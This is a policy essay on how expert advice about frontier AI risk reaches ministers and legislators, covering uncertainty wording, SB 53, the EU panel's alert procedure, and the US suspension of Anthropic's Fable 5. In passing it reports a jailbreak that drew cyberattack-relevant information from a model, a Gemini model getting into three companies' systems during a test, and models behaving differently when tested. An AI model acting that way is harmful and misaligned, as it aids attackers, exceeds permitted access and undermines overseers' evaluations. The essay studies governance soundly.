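*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw the range 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while the vague sentence could lower both. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had the same small effect on trust in projections of future deaths. That result is the most relevant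 to advice on AI, which is mostly about the future.

These experiments don't transfer perfectly to AI risk. Their figures came from official statistics and epidemiology, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe come from expert opinion. Their ranges were also narrower. The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom, while the top of a range for extreme AI risk might be a hundred times the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving a range hardly changed readers' reactions, but none of these studies tested a range from 0.1% to 10%. Still, the evidence gives officials little reason to prefer an unquantified "uncertain" on grounds of public trust, since that form did worst.

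### Two sentences about existential risk

In 2023 GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misused, misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely". In June 2026 one of its key findings was that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". A minister who read both would probably conclude that the office had become much more worried.

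In the first half of the 2023 statement, the office says only that the chance is not demonstrably zero, which fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in three. In the second half, it reports an opinion without adopting it. The office doesn't say how many of its experts "many" is or what the others thought, and it gives no date.

"Highly unlikely" is awkward because the same paper reproduces the probability yardstick, on which the term means 10% to 20%. The office defined existential risk as human extinction or the collapse of society, so on the yardstick many experts were giving that at least a one in ten chance. They almost certainly meant something lower. The body of the paper instead uses "very low likelihood", which is not on the yardstick, and reports that the experts see "few plausible routes" to such an outcome. An intelligence analyst who applies the yardstick could therefore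 read the sentence as describing an emergency, while a busy minister could take it as a reason to set the risk aside, and a campaigner could quote only the first half.

The 2026 sentence is in the office's own voice and commits it to slightly more. GO-Science requires its scenarios to be plausible, so by publishing one that could end in an existential threat, it accepts that at least one route to such a threat is plausible. The threat appears only as the most extreme case in *Take-Off*'s outlook to 2040. But "could" and "potentially" give no probability, so the sentence, taken literally, is compatible with everything the office wrote in 2023.

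The new finding's wording misleads in other ways. It uses one verb for both "serious" and "existential", so the good evidence for cyberattacks and fraud seems to support the claim about extinction too. "Without government intervention" may suggest that a British law would remove the danger, although *Take-Off* takes place mainly in America and China. PHIA warns analysts against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is. Under PHIA's analytical standards, analysts should also state how a key judgement differs from those in earlier published assessments. GO-Science explained what it had changed in its scenarios, but didn't mention the old wording in the new finding.

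A numerical version of the 2023 statement, with invented figures, might read: "Of the 40 experts who answered, half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or the collapse of society by 2100 below 2%, and a quarter put it above 10%. Our confidence is low." The minister can see from this what "many" means and that a sizeable minority disagrees.

The 2026 sentence is conditional, so it needs more than one number. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately, because a doubtful cause can still be nearly certain to produce its effect if it occurs. Suppose the office thinks there is a 10% chance of something like *Take-Off* and a 20% chance that it would end in an existential catastrophe if governments did nothing. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 2%. If intervention would halve the second figure, the overall chance would fall to 1%, and the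 minister could weigh that one-point reduction against the cost of intervening.

The true uncertainty would be much wider. If the first figure could be anywhere from 3% to 30% and the second from 5% to 50%, the product runs from 0.15% to 15%, though this somewhat overstates the range because both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme. PHIA prefers words because numbers can make a judgement look more precise than it is. That is a fair objection to a bare "2%", but hardly to a range of 0.15% to 15% with a low confidence rating. The minister could still see from the range that the office considers the risk neither negligible nor probable, which neither published sentence conveys. Readers of the next edition could also see whether the office had changed its judgement or only its wording.

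### What the press did with the reports

Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) has a neutral headline, but the article stresses uncertainty. It opens with the quotation that AI's overall trajectory remains "deeply uncertain".

Computer Weekly's account isn't sensational, but it is less informative than the report's own summary. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the summary that the trajectory to 2030 is uncertain and that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. The article repeats the first point but replaces the second with the remark that developers' investments suggest they expect gains. A reader could easily conclude that the evidence doesn't point in any direction. The article also lists AI's impact on the environment among the threats covered, although Bengio and colleagues had dropped that subject from the 2026 edition.

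The publicity for these reports was more dramatic where there was an event to describe. The press release for the safety report advertised "Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks". The UN panel's headline on the Hugging Face break-in was that the key risk factors for loss of control had come together. This was accurate, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that the panel had not predicted a severe loss of control. Panels write their own press releases, so they could put a probability or a confidence rating in the first line.

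### "Following" advice and "taking account of" it

Wording also affects who is held responsible for a decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers often said they were following the science. Rice University's *Why governments need science advice* reports that Angela McLean prefers to say that policymakers are "taking account of" scientific advice. She also said of the government, "I cannot make them use that advice."

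A minister who claims to be "following" scientific advice implies that the scientists chose the policy and are to blame if it fails. "Taking account of" the advice implies that the minister weighed it against other things, such as cost and public opinion, and then chose. Suppose a minister decides against licensing AI models and tells MPs that experts consider an existential threat highly unlikely. The MPs will then argue about the experts. If the minister says instead that the government took account of the warning and judged licensing too expensive, MPs can ask how expensive it would be and what level of risk would have changed the decision.

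McLean's phrase is weak because a minister can ignore advice and still claim to have taken account of it. In 2023 GO-Science wrote only that the evidence was insufficient, which left ministers free to wait for more. Its 2026 sentence is better in this respect because it presents the danger as depending partly on ministers' choices, though the words "without government intervention" are vague about which government should act and how.

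## What helps advice on frontier AI risk reach a decision in time?

Even well-worded advice is of little use to a minister who has already decided or who has no power to act. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether advice mattered, because governments often commission reports on things they already plan to do. The evidence is stronger when a decision-maker changes course after reading the advice, or when a policy copies details that the advice was the first to propose.

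### The British papers of 2023

The science department (DSIT) published *Frontier AI*, the main paper for the AI Safety Summit, on 25 October 2023, with GO-Science's paper on future risks as an annex. The main paper's outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about extreme AI risk. The day after publication, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, today's AISI.

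The decision came before the papers, so it was not the very fast response that the dates suggest. In April 2023, the month GO-Science began its assessment, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June and reported directly to Sunak. The institute was essentially this taskforce made permanent, with Hogarth still as chair. In September the government also named misuse and loss of control as the summit's main concerns, so the October papers didn't put those on the agenda either.

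The papers may have helped persuade other governments, and GO-Science's staff may have influenced ministers in conversation while writing them. But the institute's quick start owed more to a prime minister who wanted it and a team that already had money.

### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and pay for yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published a draft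 in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. At first it covered only whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster. Three weeks after the final report, he added transparency requirements and said he was drawing on the group's work. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| What the group recommended | SB 53 (2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
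|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices | Yes. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. | Yes |
| Outsiders assess models, with legal protection for researchers | Mostly no. Developers only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. | Yearly audits |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks. | Yes |
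| Reporting of incidents | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Thresholds that use more than computing power and can change | Partly. Computing power decides which developers the law covers, and revenue above $500 million brings the heaviest duties. Only the legislature can change the thresholds. | Computing power and cost, which a state agency could update |

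The last column weakens the case that the experts supplied the law's content, since most of the ideas were already in the bill Newsom had vetoed, some in a stronger form. SB 53 still uses computing power as its starting point, which is close to what Newsom said he objected to. The main changes were that it dropped the audits and the duty to be able to shut a model down. Wiener's July version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, the part closest to the group's advice on outside assessment, but the legislature removed them before the final vote.

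The group's influence was probably more political than technical, because it gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a weaker version of what he had refused. The link between advice and decision is still much better documented here than in the British case. Newsom had asked for the advice, and Wiener had a bill he could amend and said publicly where his amendments came from. The report would have been far less useful if it had appeared after the legislative session ended in September.

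### The EU's power to raise an alarm

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

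The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts to the AI Office. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, which is 31 on a full panel. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, test the model or request safety measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not when it closes an alert.

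A request for documents needs the support of a third of the members, but only the rapporteur who leads the task and two contributors may read what the developer sends. If an alert rested on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes it needs would come from members who had not seen them. All the members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the Commission could safely let more of them read the evidence before a vote.

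The panel does not appear to have used its power to issue qualified alerts. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none. But alerts are not among the documents that the secretariat must publish, so the panel may have issued one that was not announced.

The panel has had plenty of material for an alert. Google admitted in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) five days later, and by 24 November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act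 Newsletter #115*. This sequence is consistent with the Commission acting on the panel's advice, but also with officials responding to the news. The AI Office can act without an alert. The panel's power to issue one matters most when the office would prefer not to act, because an alert forces it to make a decision.

The panel also started late. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications in June 2025, and the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members on 1 June 2026. By then the duties on general-purpose models had applied for ten months, although the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until August 2026. The members first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

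### A decision in one day

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct the following days in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to provide information useful in a cyberattack. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so by that night it had withdrawn the models from everyone outside the company.

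The government has published no technical assessment to justify the order, and none of these accounts mentions a scientific adviser or an expert panel. The expert input on record is second-hand or comes from companies:

- Amazon's researchers wrote the report that started the affair. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model.
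- Officials reportedly told Anthropic that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified the jailbreak. This comes from a Politico story that Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) summarises.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

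Members of Congress could not find out who was assessing AI models. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked who had prepared the technical evaluations. In an August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators were still asking which agencies assess models and whether independent experts could take part. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts" for this work, as PYMNTS reported. The administration had still not published its framework for such decisions in mid-October, according to Conner (2026).

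Anthropic showed Amazon's report to an outside specialist, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested at least eight other models, including weaker ones of its own, and all could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the comparison needs only the prompts and a list of models, so government testers could probably have run it in an afternoon.

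The US government and AISI had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The accounts don't show whether anybody consulted those testers on the Friday. The clearest expert involvement came afterwards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department let Mythos return on a limited basis on 26 June after evaluating "diversion risks". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the new filter may have mattered more for the negotiations than for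 safety.

Amazon's warning very probably set the date of the order, despite what Kessler says. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected. But officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call. It is much less clear that the warning caused the decision. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before the release, and officials already distrusted Anthropic. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models, but the order covered only one company.

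### What SAGE can teach

The UK has a procedure for getting scientific advice to ministers at roughly that speed. In an emergency, the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer co-chair the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives COBR, the government's crisis committee, a single source of coordinated advice. The Institute for Government says that SAGE's membership changes with the emergency, and that the chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary meeting about an emerging risk before COBR has met. In a national security emergency, such as the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, the adviser has to rely on a smaller group of experts with security clearance.

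SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, two months before the first lockdown, so the delay came after scientists had been convened. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that before the pandemic ministers had not received a wide enough range of scientific opinion or challenged the advice enough, and that groupthink had weakened it. In its second, in November 2025, the inquiry credited SAGE with giving good advice at great speed but found that the government had never clearly told SAGE its objectives. The inquiry also wanted expert groups on economic and social effects, which SAGE was not set up to cover. It called February 2020 a lost month, and cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

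The finding about objectives fits the Fable case. Amazon reported a jailbreak that anyone could use, including Americans, but the order barred foreigners from using the model. Officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, so they may have chosen export control because it was the most readily available legal power. An adviser could have exposed the mismatch between the danger and the order in a minute or two by asking what the order was meant to prevent.

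The finding about challenge is harder to apply, because SAGE's strength is that it gives ministers one agreed view. The inquiry recommended red teams, people whose job is to find fault with the advice. That may have had some effect, since Mengesha and colleagues note that the government's 2026 assessment of its 23 emergency capabilities was the first to include red-teaming. For an AI incident, assigning one person to argue that the model adds nothing new would be a modest start.

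The comparison with Covid-19 fails in several places. In March 2020 infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay roughly quadrupled them. Even at the fastest rate the UN panel reports, the length of task that AI can complete takes eight months to quadruple. A committee too slow for an epidemic may be fast enough to advise on a trend in AI capabilities, though not to respond to an AI agent already inside a hospital's network. Hospitals and public laboratories produced most of the data on the virus, whereas companies hold the data on their AI models. Unlike a virus, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. British ministers could close British schools, but they had no say over Fable. According to the MP Al Carns, whom Nolan quotes, British hospitals and researchers were using it when it went offline.

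### Permanent testers and occasional panels

AISI's main advantage over a panel is that its staff are already at work when something happens. They had tested Fable's safeguards before its release, while the EU took 15 months to appoint its panel's members after adopting the panel's rules. An existing panel can move faster than that, as the UN panel did with its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, but its members have other jobs.

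The two are more evenly matched on access. AISI sees unreleased models, but only because the companies agree to it. The EU's experts have no direct access, though they can ask the Commission to use its legal powers. AISI's arrangement works better as long as relations with the companies are good. The EU's should work better once a company has something to hide, but no public case has yet tested this.

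AISI is weakest on independence from ministers. It is part of the government, which in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and moved its work away from questions such as bias. Nobody may instruct the members of the EU's panel, and they may not work for an AI provider during their term. The panel is not wholly separate from the two international ones, however, because Bengio sits on all three. A member's later job can also change how independent a panel looks. Anthropic has announced that Cuéllar, who helped lead California's group, is joining as its first chief global affairs officer. That doesn't discredit the group's 2025 report, but critics of SB 53 will be able to cite the appointment.

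If a government can fund either testers or a panel, but not both, it should probably choose the testers, because a panel without test results has to rely on what companies tell it. But the testers need somebody outside the government who can insist on an answer when their findings are unwelcome. The EU has written that right into law, but the UK has no equivalent for AI. The UK could also save time by giving a few dozen AI specialists security clearance now, so that an emergency SAGE meeting could include people who understand the models and are allowed to see the evidence. The Covid-19 Inquiry made a similar proposal for a standing register of experts.

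Britain's newest body, the AI Taskforce that Patrick Vallance has chaired since July 2026, has no connection with Hogarth's. Its job is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*, and the announcement does not mention safety. Few people know emergency advice better than Vallance, who co-chaired SAGE through most of the pandemic, but he has also spent two years as a minister and now has a programme to deliver. He reports directly to the Prime Minister. In an AI emergency McLean would convene the scientists, but the Prime Minister might well call Vallance first.
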